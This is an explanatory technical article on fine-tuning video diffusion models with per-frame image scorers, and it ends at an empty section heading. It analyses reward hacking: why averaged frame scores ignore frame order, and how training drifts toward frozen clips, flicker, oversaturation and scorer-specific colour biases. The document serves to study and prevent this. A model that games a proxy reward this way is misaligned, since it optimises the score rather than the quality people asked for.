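# Exploiting per-frame image rewards when fine-tuning video diffusion models

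## Video diffusion models, image scorers and reward fine-tuning

A video diffusion model is a neural network that generates a short video from random noise, usually guided by a text prompt. It is trained mainly on a very large collection of web videos. Many of these are dull or poorly filmed, so developers often add a second, shorter round of training that moves the model's output towards what people like. This round trains the model to increase a number called the reward. Many projects compute the reward with an image scorer, a model that rates a single picture for quality, appeal or fit to a prompt, which they apply to the video one frame at a time. The resulting score does not measure how one frame follows another, so training can raise it while colours oversaturate, the picture flickers, or objects change shape as they move.

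### How the model turns noise into frames

Most video diffusion models work on a compressed copy of the video, called the latent, because raw pixels would take too much memory. *InstructVideo* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to fine-tune a video model on human preferences. It starts from ModelScopeT2V, an open text-to-video model that produces 16 frames of 256 by 256 pixels. That model's encoder shrinks each frame eightfold in height and width, so the network handles a stack of sixteen 32-by-32 grids.

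During training, developers take the latent $z$ of a real video and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As the step number $t$ runs from 1 to 1,000, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so $z_1$ is almost the clean video and $z_{1000}$ is almost pure noise. The network receives $z_t$, $t$ and the caption, and training minimises the squared error of its estimate of $\epsilon$. To generate a video, a sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise the network estimates, typically over 20 to 50 steps. A decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels. Each step processes all the frames together rather than generating them one after another.

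Many newer models use flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise to data. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) writes the mixture of noise $x_0$ and data $x_1$ as a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and the network's target is $x_1 - x_0$. In reward fine-tuning, this change mainly affects the policy-gradient methods described below.

Where a model stores motion depends on its architecture. Older systems such as ModelScopeT2V use a U-Net, a convolutional network first built for images. Its original layers process each frame separately, and added temporal layers mix information across frames. These temporal layers hold much of what the model has learned about movement, and a developer can train or freeze them on their own. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *Video Generation Models*, a survey of fine-tuning methods, that newer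 large systems such as Wan and HunyuanVideo use diffusion transformers, which cut the latent into small space-time tokens and mark each with its position and time. With joint space-time attention, every token can use information from every other token in every frame, so appearance and motion share the same weights. Newer encoders also compress time along with height and width, which, as Li and colleagues note, makes precise motion harder to control in later training.

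With joint attention, a gradient from single frames alone still passes through the weights that keep the frames consistent with each other. A developer could freeze the temporal layers of a U-Net to protect them, but joint attention has no separate temporal layers to freeze.

Video diffusion models form coarse structure first and refine it later, as Yuan and colleagues also describe. In the first denoising steps, the latent is nearly all noise, and the network can recover only where the large light and dark masses lie and how they shift from frame to frame. This is enough to settle layout and broad motion, but not fur or skin texture. As the noise shrinks, finer detail becomes recoverable. The last steps fill in texture and final colour but can hardly alter the layout.

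In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) interrupted the 40-step generation of still images at different points, had the network predict the clean image, and scored the prediction. Up to step 15, every image scored low. The better ones began to score higher between steps 15 and 30, but only after step 30 could the score generally distinguish good final images from bad ones. An image scorer therefore gives a usable signal late in generation, when layout is mostly fixed but texture and colour can still change.

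### The image scorers

Five scorers recur in the video experiments. Three build on CLIP, a model that maps images and text to vectors in a shared space, where an image and a matching caption lie close together.

The LAION aesthetic predictor is the simplest of the five and the only one that takes no prompt. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes it as a linear model that turns CLIP's image vector into a guess at how much people would like the picture on a scale from 1 to 10. Schuhmann, the founder of the non-profit LAION, also tried more complex networks. Some had slightly lower prediction error, but he preferred the linear model's rankings by eye. The ratings came from three collections: photographs from an online photography contest (the AVA dataset), AI-generated pictures that enthusiasts had rated, and images of logos. When Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic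 Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, audited the predictor, they counted 428,632 training images, about 60% of them contest photographs. Just 294 people had rated the AI-generated images and 18 the logos. (Their counts for these two collections differ from Schuhmann's, who gave about 176,000 and 15,000 where they found 146,372 and 26,730.)

This predictor's scores cluster in the middle of the scale, so a gain of half a point is large. The contest ratings average about 5.5, and *NIMA* (2017), a paper on predicting such ratings, reports that a model trained on them typically predicts values close to that mean. When Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, only 177 reached 6.5, a common threshold for "high quality" in computer vision.

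The other four scorers take an image and its prompt, and learn from comparisons instead of ratings. People look at pictures that share a prompt and choose or rank them. Training then adjusts the score $s$ so that the better picture tends to get the higher number, using

$$P(\text{1 preferred to 2}) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}$$

or a close variant. Only the difference $s_1 - s_2$ affects this probability. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and one score on its own says little.

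*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduces HPSv2, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on the choices of 57 paid annotators. The annotators had no special training in art and were told to weigh an image's appeal against its fit to the prompt. The score is 100 times the dot product of the prompt and image vectors. Several video projects use HPSv2.1, a later release that takes the same inputs. The two releases have separate scales, so their scores can't be compared with each other.

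PickScore has nearly the same design but was trained on different people's choices. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where anyone could type a prompt, receive two images and choose one or declare a tie. The training set contains choices from 4,375 users, who judged images generated from their own prompts. Kirstain et al. regard this as the main advantage over paid labelling, since a paid annotator does not know what the writer of a prompt had in mind.

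For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues hired annotators through a data company and trained them with written criteria. For each prompt, the annotators rated four to nine images for fit, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them. The scorer uses BLIP, another image-and-text model, combines the image and prompt through attention, and outputs a score that can be negative.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), the newest scorer, replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a much larger vision-language model, and added high-quality photographs and images from recent generators to the training data. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, except for a portion that came with users' own choices on the image service Midjourney. The model outputs a mean and a spread for each score, so that pairs on which people disagree distort the model less.

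The table shows how much human data each scorer was trained on and what its scores look like. Most figures come from the scorers' own papers, but the museum medians are from Taylor and colleagues and the PickScore values are from Liu and colleagues.

| Scorer | Input | Human data | Scores in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Image | 428,632 rated images | Nominally 1 to 10; medians of 4.3 to 5.7 across museum departments |
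| HPSv2 | Image and prompt | 798,090 choices | Averages of about 23 to 28 for 20 image generators |
| PickScore | Image and prompt | 583,747 comparisons | 22.5 and 23.1 for two fine-tuned generators |
| ImageReward | Image and prompt | 136,892 ranked pairs | Averages of −1.24 to 0.54 for six generators |
| HPSv3 | Image and prompt | 1.17 million comparisons | Averages of −0.24 to 10.55 for 11 generators |

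Even on still images, these scorers are noisy proxies for human preference. On the test set of Kirstain and colleagues, which gives partial credit for ties, random guessing and the LAION predictor both score 56.8%, human experts 68.0% and PickScore 70.5%. On the newer test set of Ma and colleagues, HPSv2 and PickScore pick the preferred image about 65% of the time, ImageReward 58.6% and HPSv3 76.9%. This result somewhat overstates HPSv3's advantage, because the test images come from its own dataset. On the HPSv2 and PickScore test sets, it beats those scorers by only about two points. The scorers also favour certain colours and styles, which a later section describes.

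### The per-frame reward

To score a video with an image scorer $r$, developers apply it to the frames and take the average. For a video of $F$ frames $x^1,\dots,x^F$ and a prompt $c$:

$$R = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} r(x^i, c)$$

*Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues, 2024), which introduces the fine-tuning method VADER, sums the per-frame rewards. This differs from averaging them only by the constant factor $F$, the number of frames. With the LAION predictor, the reward does not depend on the prompt.

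A common variant scores a few randomly drawn frames. *T2V-Turbo* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a method for training fast video generators, draws six frames per video. Yuan and colleagues divide the 16 frames into four equal segments and draw one frame from each. If every frame is equally likely to be drawn, the average score over the drawn frames equals $R$ in expectation, so subsampling on its own makes the signal noisier but does not change the training target. Neither version depends on the order of the frames, as the next section proves.

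Developers had practical reasons to use image scorers. When Yuan and colleagues began, no reward model for human preferences about video existed, and they judged it prohibitively expensive to collect enough comparisons to train one. They argued that preferences about images should carry over because videos are natural extensions of images. They also wrote that a good video depends on the quality of its frames and on fluid motion between them, and an image scorer addresses only frame quality. The 2026 survey by Li and colleagues still describes reliable supervision for temporal properties as scarce and expensive.

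The other reason is memory. Backpropagating from the score to the generator requires storing the decoded frames and the intermediate results of the decoder and scorer, and memory use grows in proportion to the number of frames. Prabhudesai and colleagues decode only the sampled frames and leave the rest as latents. This and other savings let their code train on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Decoding only some frames suits encoders that treat each frame separately. If an encoder also compresses time, one slice of the latent covers several frames, so the saving is likely to shrink.

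A video reward, by contrast, is computed from several frames together, so it can depend on their order. T2V-Turbo uses a video reward in addition to its image reward, and some VADER experiments use only a video reward.

### Three routes from the reward to the weights

Direct reward backpropagation treats the whole chain from weights to score as one differentiable function. The gradient passes from the scorer through the pixels of each scored frame, the decoder and the final latent, then back through the denoising steps to the weights. Each pixel of each scored frame therefore receives its own correction. Storing every denoising step takes a lot of memory, so developers shorten the chain. Yuan and colleagues and Prabhudesai and colleagues both send the gradient through a single step and use LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Xu and colleagues had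 earlier used direct backpropagation for images. They found training on the last step alone very unstable, so they picked a random step between 30 and 40 of 40 and added the original training loss as a regulariser. A gradient through the last steps acts where texture and colour form, but updating the weights also changes the early steps because the same network runs at every step.

Consistency distillation offers a cheaper place to attach the reward. Its purpose is speed: it trains a student to jump from any point on the path between noise and video straight to the end of that path. In T2V-Turbo the student receives a noisy latent and predicts the clean video in one jump. The teacher, an ordinary diffusion model, moves the same latent a short way along the path, and a slowly updated copy of the student jumps from there. The distillation loss $L_{CD}$ is the distance between the two predictions,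 which should agree. The student's one-jump prediction exists anyway, so Li and colleagues decode it, score it, and subtract the scores from the loss:

$$L = L_{CD} - \beta_{img} J_{img} - \beta_{vid} J_{vid}$$

Here $J_{img}$ is the sum of HPSv2.1 scores over the six frames and $J_{vid}$ is a video reward. Training does not require backpropagating through a chain of denoising steps. The weights $\beta$ control how far the student can depart from the teacher to increase the rewards. With VideoCrafter2 as the teacher, they are 1 for the image reward and 2 for the video reward. The trained student generates a video in four to eight steps.

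Policy-gradient methods need only the number itself, so they also work with scorers that have no usable gradient. They treat each denoising step as a random choice with a known probability. The model generates complete videos, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring videos more likely and those behind low-scoring ones less likely. DDPO brought this approach to diffusion models. GRPO, which came from language models, generates a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and compares them with each other. Output $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

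$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and a clipping rule limits how far any one update can shift the probabilities. Flow-matching models pose a problem here, because their usual sampler is deterministic after the initial noise and has no choices to reinforce. Liu and colleagues explain how Flow-GRPO solves it by adding fresh noise during sampling. In its standard form every step receives the same advantage, the early ones that set layout as well as the late ones that set texture.

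These methods expose a video to the faults of a frame scorer in different ways. Backpropagation provides pixel-level gradients and learns faster. When Prabhudesai and colleagues compared VADER with DDPO after 100 optimization steps, VADER's lead in reward grew with the resolution of the video. But a faster rise in reward is not evidence that the videos are better. GRPO uses one number for a whole video and divides by the standard deviation within each group. Even if the videos in a group differ by only a few hundredths in frame score, the best of them is reinforced as strongly as if the differences were large. A small, consistent quirk of the scorer can therefore steer training once the large differences between videos have gone.

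### Reward hacking, over-optimization and VBench

Reward hacking means raising the score used in training without improving what the score was meant to measure, or while damaging it. Liu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for shortcuts that raise the reward while true perceptual quality falls. Over-optimization means training past the point where further gains in reward coincide with falling real quality. A run can improve the videos at first, with sharper frames and a better fit to the prompt, and over-optimize only later. Hacking can also start immediately, if the easiest way to raise the score doesn't improve the videos. The training reward rises in both cases, so detecting either problem requires measuring the videos by other means.

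Besides human raters, the usual means is VBench, a benchmark that scores generated videos on 16 dimensions. Seven of them make up a quality score, the other nine a semantic score, and a weighted sum of the two gives the total (a later section deals with the weights). Six of the quality dimensions matter for the evidence that follows:

- Temporal flickering: freedom from rapid changes of brightness, colour or texture between frames, so a higher score means less flicker.
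- Motion smoothness: how far movement proceeds without jerks or jumps.
- Dynamic degree: how much motion the video contains, based on optical flow, an estimate of how pixels move between frames.
- Subject consistency: how well the main subject keeps its appearance from beginning to end.
- Aesthetic quality: the visual appeal of the frames.
- Image quality: the technical quality of the frames, such as freedom from blur and noise.

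Scores vary much more between models on some dimensions than on others. Across the 11 models that Li and colleagues compare in the main results for T2V-Turbo, temporal flickering scores range only from 97.48 to 99.77, while dynamic degree scores range from 18.89 to 66.39. A still picture repeated for every frame would score very well on flicker, smoothness and consistency. Gen-2, a commercial system from Runway, has the highest subject consistency of the 11, at 97.61, and the lowest dynamic degree.

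## What an average of frame scores cannot detect

The per-frame reward $R$ adds up one number per frame, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If $\sigma$ is any reordering of the $F$ frames, then

$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} r(x^{\sigma(i)}, c) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} r(x^{i}, c)$$

because both sides contain the same terms. Playing a clip backwards is one such reordering, so a motorcycle that moves backwards, like one in the distillation experiments described later, can earn the same reward as one that moves forwards. A 16-frame video has about 21 trillion possible orders. Nearly all of them are unwatchable, and all of them have the same $R$.

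*IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) shows this in practice. The test cut generated videos into six segments, rearranged the segments so that none stayed in place, and checked which version each scorer rated higher. Human raters chose the original in every pair they judged. PickScore, applied separately to six frames of each clip, chose it in 45.0% of 1,000 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The two versions' scores differed only because the six sampled positions held different frames after the rearrangement. Averaged over all 81 frames, the scores would have been equal. Yet PickScore was the most accurate of the 11 models tested at telling a strong generator's videos from those of weaker ones, at 81.3%. A developer who checks a frame scorer only on comparisons between generators could easily overestimate how well it judges video.

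Frame scores can be combined in ways other than taking the mean. *A Comparative Evaluation of Temporal Pooling Methods for Blind Video Quality Assessment* (2020) describes the mean as the most widely used method and compares it with rules that have a memory, such as one that tracks the lowest score among the preceding frames. Those rules depend on the order of the scores, as does a mean that gives more weight to the middle of the video. But all of these rules use only the scores, so each gives the same result for two videos with the same scores in the same order, even if the frames fit together well in one video and badly in the other.

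### Each frame gets its own gradient

Direct reward backpropagation starts from the derivative of $R$ with respect to the pixels of each frame. Only one term of the sum contains frame $i$, so

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial x^i} = \frac{1}{F}\,\frac{\partial r(x^i,c)}{\partial x^i}$$

The correction for frame 5 is the same whether frame 6 shows the same dog half a step later, a different dog, or an empty street.

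Compare a reward with an added penalty on change, $-\lambda\sum_i \lVert x^{i+1}-x^i\rVert^2$. For any frame except the first and last, the penalty contributes $2\lambda\,(x^{i-1}+x^{i+1}-2x^i)$ to the gradient, which pulls the frame towards the average of its two neighbours. The per-frame reward has no term of this kind. (The penalty has an obvious defect of its own: a frozen clip avoids it completely.)

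Without such a term, colours can start to jitter even though every frame's score improves. As an illustration, suppose a red coat has a saturation of 60 out of 100 in four consecutive frames, and the scorer gives higher scores to stronger colour. How steeply the score rises with saturation depends on the rest of the frame, such as how much of the coat is visible and what is behind it. One update might therefore move the saturation to 70, 63, 71 and 62. All four frames now score higher, so the reward goes up, but the coat's colour pulses when the video plays.

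Neural scorers add another source of unevenness. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, point out that reward models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs altered in ways that mislead a network, and that this leads to artefacts in the generated images. $R$ does not require an artefact to keep the same form or position in neighbouring frames, so a faint false texture that is hard to notice in a still image may shimmer in a video.

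Policy-gradient methods do not backpropagate through the pixels, but the averaged reward is still invariant to frame order. If two videos in a GRPO group contain the same frames in different orders, they receive the same advantage.

### A four-frame example

The following scores are invented, on the scale of HPSv2 without its factor of 100.

| Video | Frame scores | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth clip | 0.24, 0.27, 0.29, 0.24 | 0.26 |
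| The same clip played backwards | 0.24, 0.29, 0.27, 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Its first frame, frozen | 0.24, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Its best frame, frozen | 0.29, 0.29, 0.29, 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Slideshow of four unrelated pictures | 0.29, 0.29, 0.29, 0.29 | 0.29 |

The frozen best frame and the slideshow both score 0.03 higher than the smooth clip. That gap is larger than the gain Yuan and colleagues report from their whole fine-tuning run, which raised the average score on prompts about the animals in their training data by about 0.02, from 0.2506 to 0.2717. In a GRPO group of these three clips, the smooth clip would get an advantage of −1.41 and the other two +0.71 each. Training would therefore make the smooth clip less likely and reinforce both failures equally.

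The frozen clip would win with other numbers too, because the highest frame score is never below the average. Holding a video's best frame therefore gives a still video that scores at least as well, with a tie only if all the frames score the same. Holding some other frame may lower the reward, as holding the first frame does here. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, also note that when frames are scored independently, repeating the first frame reproduces that frame's score, which need not equal the mean of the original clip.

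No pooling rule can distinguish the frozen best frame from the slideshow, because their lists of scores are identical. The reward has to compare the frames themselves.

$R$ allows both freezing and incoherence because it scores each of the $F$ frames as a separate picture. A video can score well by repeating one good picture or by showing a different good picture in every frame. Which way a model drifts depends on the generator and on where its frames start. Motion shrinks if the nearest improvements make neighbouring frames more alike, while objects change shape or colour between frames if each frame has a different improvement close by. Prabhudesai and colleagues list both failures as possible results of their objective.

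### Coherence has to come from the original model

Since $R$ gives a smooth clip no advantage over a shuffled one, the tuned model's preference for smooth clips has to come from the model it started as. A common way to keep the two models close is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$\max_p\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[R(x)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of videos from the original model and $p$ that of the tuned one. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $p$ has moved from $p_0$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, give the best possible $p$:

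$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short, and *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) gives it for $\beta = 1$. Substituting the definition of the divergence turns the objective into $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term does not depend on $p$, and a divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The maximum is therefore at $p = p^*$.

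Now compare any two videos $a$ and $b$ under $p^*$. The constant $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

If $b$ is a shuffled copy of $a$, the rewards are equal and the exponential is 1. Ideal tuning therefore leaves the odds between a clip and its shuffled copy the same as after the original training, for every $\beta$. The risk is that tuning raises the odds of incoherent videos whose frames score higher than those of coherent ones.

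Suppose the original model is 1,000 times as likely to produce a certain smooth clip as a certain flickering one, and the flickering clip scores 0.03 higher. The tuned model is then $1{,}000 \times e^{-0.03/\beta}$ times as likely to produce the smooth clip as the flickering one.

| $\beta$ | Likelier clip after tuning | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Smooth | about 370 to 1 |
| 0.01 | Smooth | about 50 to 1 |
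| 0.0043 | Neither | about even |
| 0.003 | Flicker | about 22 to 1 |
| 0.001 | Flicker | about 11 billion to 1 |

The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on $1/\beta$. Between the second row and the fourth, $\beta$ falls by a factor of about three and the odds change by a factor of about 1,100. Flicker becomes the more likely outcome once its score advantage exceeds $\beta \ln(1{,}000)$, or about $6.9\beta$.

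The scale of the reward also matters. Multiplying the scores by 100, as HPSv2 does, without changing $\beta$ is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by 100, and summing over 16 frames instead of averaging is equivalent to dividing it by 16. A $\beta$ that was safe with one scorer or frame count may therefore not be safe with another.

Real training runs only approximate this calculation. According to Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, most methods for reward fine-tuning of diffusion models optimise the reward with little regard for the original model. Without the penalty, only practical limits such as LoRA, small updates and early stopping keep the tuned model near its starting point. Adding the penalty in the obvious way does not lead to $p^*$ either. For instance, if the sampler adds no noise after the start, the starting noise fully determines the video, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that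 the usual formulation of the penalty then has no effect. In flow-matching models, developers usually penalise changes in the direction that the network predicts, but Passaro and colleagues explain that this controls the distribution of finished outputs only indirectly.

### What still ties the frames together

The argument so far concerns the reward. Training changes the generator's weights $\theta$, and each weight affects many frames:

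$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} \left(\frac{\partial x^i}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial r(x^i,c)}{\partial x^i}$$

The right-hand factor in each term concerns a single frame. $\partial x^i/\partial\theta$ describes how that frame responds to weights that also produce its neighbours, partly through temporal layers or joint attention. An update that makes the coat redder in frame 3 will usually make it redder in frames 2 and 4 too, because the network produces the three coats in much the same way. LoRA limits how the update can change the weights, and a uniform shift in colour is probably among the easiest changes to learn. Encoders that compress time couple the frames further, because several frames share one slice of the latent. The coat in the earlier illustration would therefore pulse less in a real model, and might not pulse at all.

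Yuan and colleagues found that when their model's handling of time deteriorated, the individual frames often got worse too, which they attribute to "the intertwined nature of spatial and temporal parameters". Worse frames lower the reward, so an image scorer can give some warning of a temporal collapse, provided the collapse is bad enough to degrade the frames.

Milder motion faults can also show in single frames. When two of a dog's legs merge as it walks, for example, the deformity is visible in a single frame. In another IsoVRBench test, Li and colleagues kept 8 or 12 frames of a clip and had the generator fill in new motion between them. PickScore scored the original higher in 68.3% of pairs, well above chance, even though it scored frames one at a time. The new frames came from 30 denoising steps and the originals from 50, so a small loss of picture quality might explain part of this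 result. But when human raters compared single frames from 45 such pairs, they judged 41 pairs equal.

Motion blur is the most direct link between movement and frame scores. Fast movement often smears a frame, and a smeared frame tends to score lower. Yuan and colleagues show a video of a walking dog from the untuned model, in which a sudden movement blurs one frame. The frame became sharper as tuning went on, as a developer would want. But a generator can also avoid blur by moving the dog less, and $R$ does not distinguish between the two solutions.

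### Reading several frames is not enough

It would be natural to conclude that a video reward solves the problem. A score computed from several frames together *can* depend on their order, but nothing guarantees that it will. On the shuffled clips of IsoVRBench, Li and colleagues found that the best dedicated reward model, called VideoReward, chose the original in only 60.8% of pairs. Six of the nine reward models were at or below chance. (PickScore is one of the six; the others were built for video.)

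Going from four frames to the most that each model accepts raised average accuracy on shuffled clips by only 1.5 points. VideoReward gained 16.9 points, reaching 66.1%, while GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model used as a judge, lost 6.6. Training was far more effective. Two reward models trained on deliberately damaged clips, including shuffled ones, reached 84.9% and 89.5% on new prompts.

*From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations in Video LLM-as-a-Judge via Self-Generated Comparisons* (2026) tests whether judges are sensitive to frame order. Judges trained on temporal comparisons performed closer to chance on questions about order when the frames were shuffled, and below chance when they were reversed. A judge that ignored order would have performed equally well on the original, shuffled and reversed frames.

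Another approach builds the dependence on time into the reward formula. *SPAR* (2026) makes still clips by repeating single frames of the generated video. A world model, a network that predicts how a scene will continue, processes both the generated video and the still clips. The reward is the model's prediction error on the still clips minus its error on the generated video. If the generated video is frozen, the two errors are equal and the reward is zero, however attractive the frame.

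### Unpunished failures and sought failures

A failure is *unpunished* if it doesn't lower the reward and *sought* if it raises it. The invariance argument proves that disorder is unpunished, since shuffling or reversing a clip doesn't change its reward. If a video's frames differ in score, a frozen video that repeats its best frame would score higher. So would a slideshow of different pictures, if enough pictures score as well as that frame.

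A slideshow can have a high average frame score, but this does not prove that training will produce one. A gradient method changes the weights in small steps, starting from a model whose videos are mostly smooth. For training to end in slideshows, the reward would have to keep rising while the network lost much of what it had learned about movement. This may not be possible, or training may first raise the reward in a simpler way, such as by making the colour richer in every frame.

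Stillness is easier to reach, since a model can reduce motion gradually and may gain sharper frames as it does so. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) may have observed this in *Reward-Forcing*. They trained a fast version of the video model Wan2.1 with ImageReward, scoring either the last frame of each video or randomly chosen frames. Measured motion was more than 10 percentage points lower with random frames than with the last frame. They attribute the drop mainly to ImageReward not measuring continuity between frames. That explains why the loss of motion wasn't penalised, but it cannot fully explain the drop, because ImageReward doesn't measure continuity when it scores only the last frame either. Something about scoring frames throughout the video must have favoured stillness. Blur is one possible cause. Zhang and colleagues suggest another, which is that their model generates video in sequence,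 so rewarding only the end may constrain the earlier motion less.

Some video rewards favour stillness much more directly. *WorldAlign* (2026) rewards videos whose static background fits a consistent three-dimensional scene. It notes that a generator can satisfy this by hardly moving the camera, so it adds a penalty for too little camera motion. The video-editing study by Li and colleagues measured the problem by repeating every second or every fourth frame of edited clips, or by freezing the clips. A common consistency measure, which compares image features between neighbouring frames, rose from 0.869 for the original clips to 1.000 for the frozen ones. A composite reward that included such measures gave its top score to one of the damaged versions in 97% of cases, but human raters preferred the originals to the clips with repeated frames in 96% to 98% of votes. An average of frame scores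 has no built-in preference for stillness, so in this respect it is safer than a badly designed video reward.

Motion loss does not always appear, even when researchers look for it. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the editing model UniVideo on the composite reward, motion fell by 61% in the clips that had real movement to begin with. But when they used the same reward on another video model, CogVideoX-2b, motion rose by 19%.

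## Colour and style biases that image scorers bring with them

If an image scorer gives slightly higher scores to richer colour, training can increase the saturation of every frame by the same amount, making the video garish while leaving it as smooth as before. Because this effect doesn't depend on how frames change over time, studies of image generators can isolate it.

If people usually judged the more vivid picture better in a scorer's training data, the scorer learns to reward vividness, but the data may include few examples where more vividness stopped helping. The LAION predictor is a simple case because it is linear in CLIP's image vector, so a feature that raises the score adds the same amount per unit, however strong it already is.

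### Preference rewards and prompt-matching rewards

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of training the image generator Janus-Pro on different rewards. One reward was HPS. Two others, the object detector Grounding DINO and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge the match, checked the image against its prompt. Another run combined HPS with Grounding DINO. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, but the plots for HPS stop at 1,200 because its measurements began to collapse soon afterwards.

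Training on HPS raised aesthetic scores but lowered scores for prompt fit. The images had vibrant backgrounds and striking, often oversaturated colours, and adding the detector did not fix this. The prompt-matching rewards led to simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, with lower aesthetic scores.

Hong and colleagues found warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and merged bodies under every reward, including the preference reward HPS. The GRPO survey by Liu and colleagues, which calls this study ArtifactReward, divides the problems by reward type more neatly than these results do. It attributes oversaturated colour, extreme contrast and over-stylization to preference rewards, and deformed objects to prompt-matching rewards.

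They also tested the scorers on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible artefacts. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, ImageReward in 68% and the LAION predictor in only 42%. These scorers would therefore often fail to penalise a dog whose legs merge, the example from the previous section, even when the error is visible in a single frame.

The remedy, ArtifactReward, asks a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. An automatic procedure refined the question on about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward chose correctly in 80% of the pairs. The table shows how GPT-4o judged the results when Hong and colleagues added it to HPS.

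| Training reward | Realism, small model | Aesthetics, small model | Realism, large model | Aesthetics, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

Using HPS as the only reward made the small model's images more realistic but the large model's less realistic. A plausible reason is that a weak generator has more obvious faults for the scorer to correct, while a strong one has more realism to lose. Two model sizes are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that a reward that helped an old generator may not help a new one.

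### Which way the scorers pull

In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues at Tencent (2025) write that HPSv2 is biased towards reddish tones, PickScore towards purple images and ImageReward towards overexposed regions. They state this in their introduction and do not measure the hues.

Their human ratings are firmer evidence of a loss of realism. They trained FLUX.1-dev, a strong open image generator, on HPSv2.1 with several methods, and annotators rated images for 500 prompts. Before training, 8.2% of the images earned the top grade for realism. The share fell to 5.5% with ReFL, the direct backpropagation method of Xu and colleagues, and to 5.3% with DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for visual generators. The HPS score rose from 0.289 to 0.298 with ReFL and 0.297 with DanceGRPO. DanceGRPO often made surfaces too glossy and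 edges too bright. A third method, DRaFT-LV, raised the HPS score to 0.296 with almost no change in realism (8.3%), so a higher score does not always come with a loss of realism.

Longer training can cause much worse distortions. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the HPSv2 score kept rising while the images became severely oversaturated around step 160. When UnifiedReward was the scorer, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. Ma and colleagues found that training on HPSv2 added meaningless accessories and decorative spots of light that the prompt had not mentioned. Training on their own scorer, HPSv3, produced fewer of these.

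HPSv3 is still biased towards attractive images that ignore the prompt. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives an example where the prompt asks for a black-and-white image. In this paper, training adjusted only the sampler's settings, and for most settings the images won more comparisons under HPSv3 but fewer under Gemini, a general-purpose model used as a second judge.

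Other scorers have the opposite bias. Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) found that two newer aesthetic predictors, ArtiMuse and UniPercept, gave many of their highest scores to black-and-white photographs. Training a video model with either as the reward might well make its videos less colourful.

Reports on PickScore conflict. Shen and colleagues say it scores smooth images higher, whereas Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, found that training with it added texture. Both trained versions of FLUX, but Shen and colleagues used direct backpropagation and Wang and Yu used GRPO. The easiest ways to raise the same scorer's score may differ between training methods, so the result can't be reliably predicted from a list of the colours and textures it scores highly.

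Colour can also shift for reasons other than the scorer. *MixGRPO* (2025) compared two training runs with the same rewards and settings, except that one used a shortcut early in sampling. That run produced more saturated images with less fine detail, and the problem grew as training continued. Its HPS, PickScore and ImageReward scores were all lower, so oversaturation in a tuned model doesn't prove that the scorer rewarded it.

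### Where the preferences may come from

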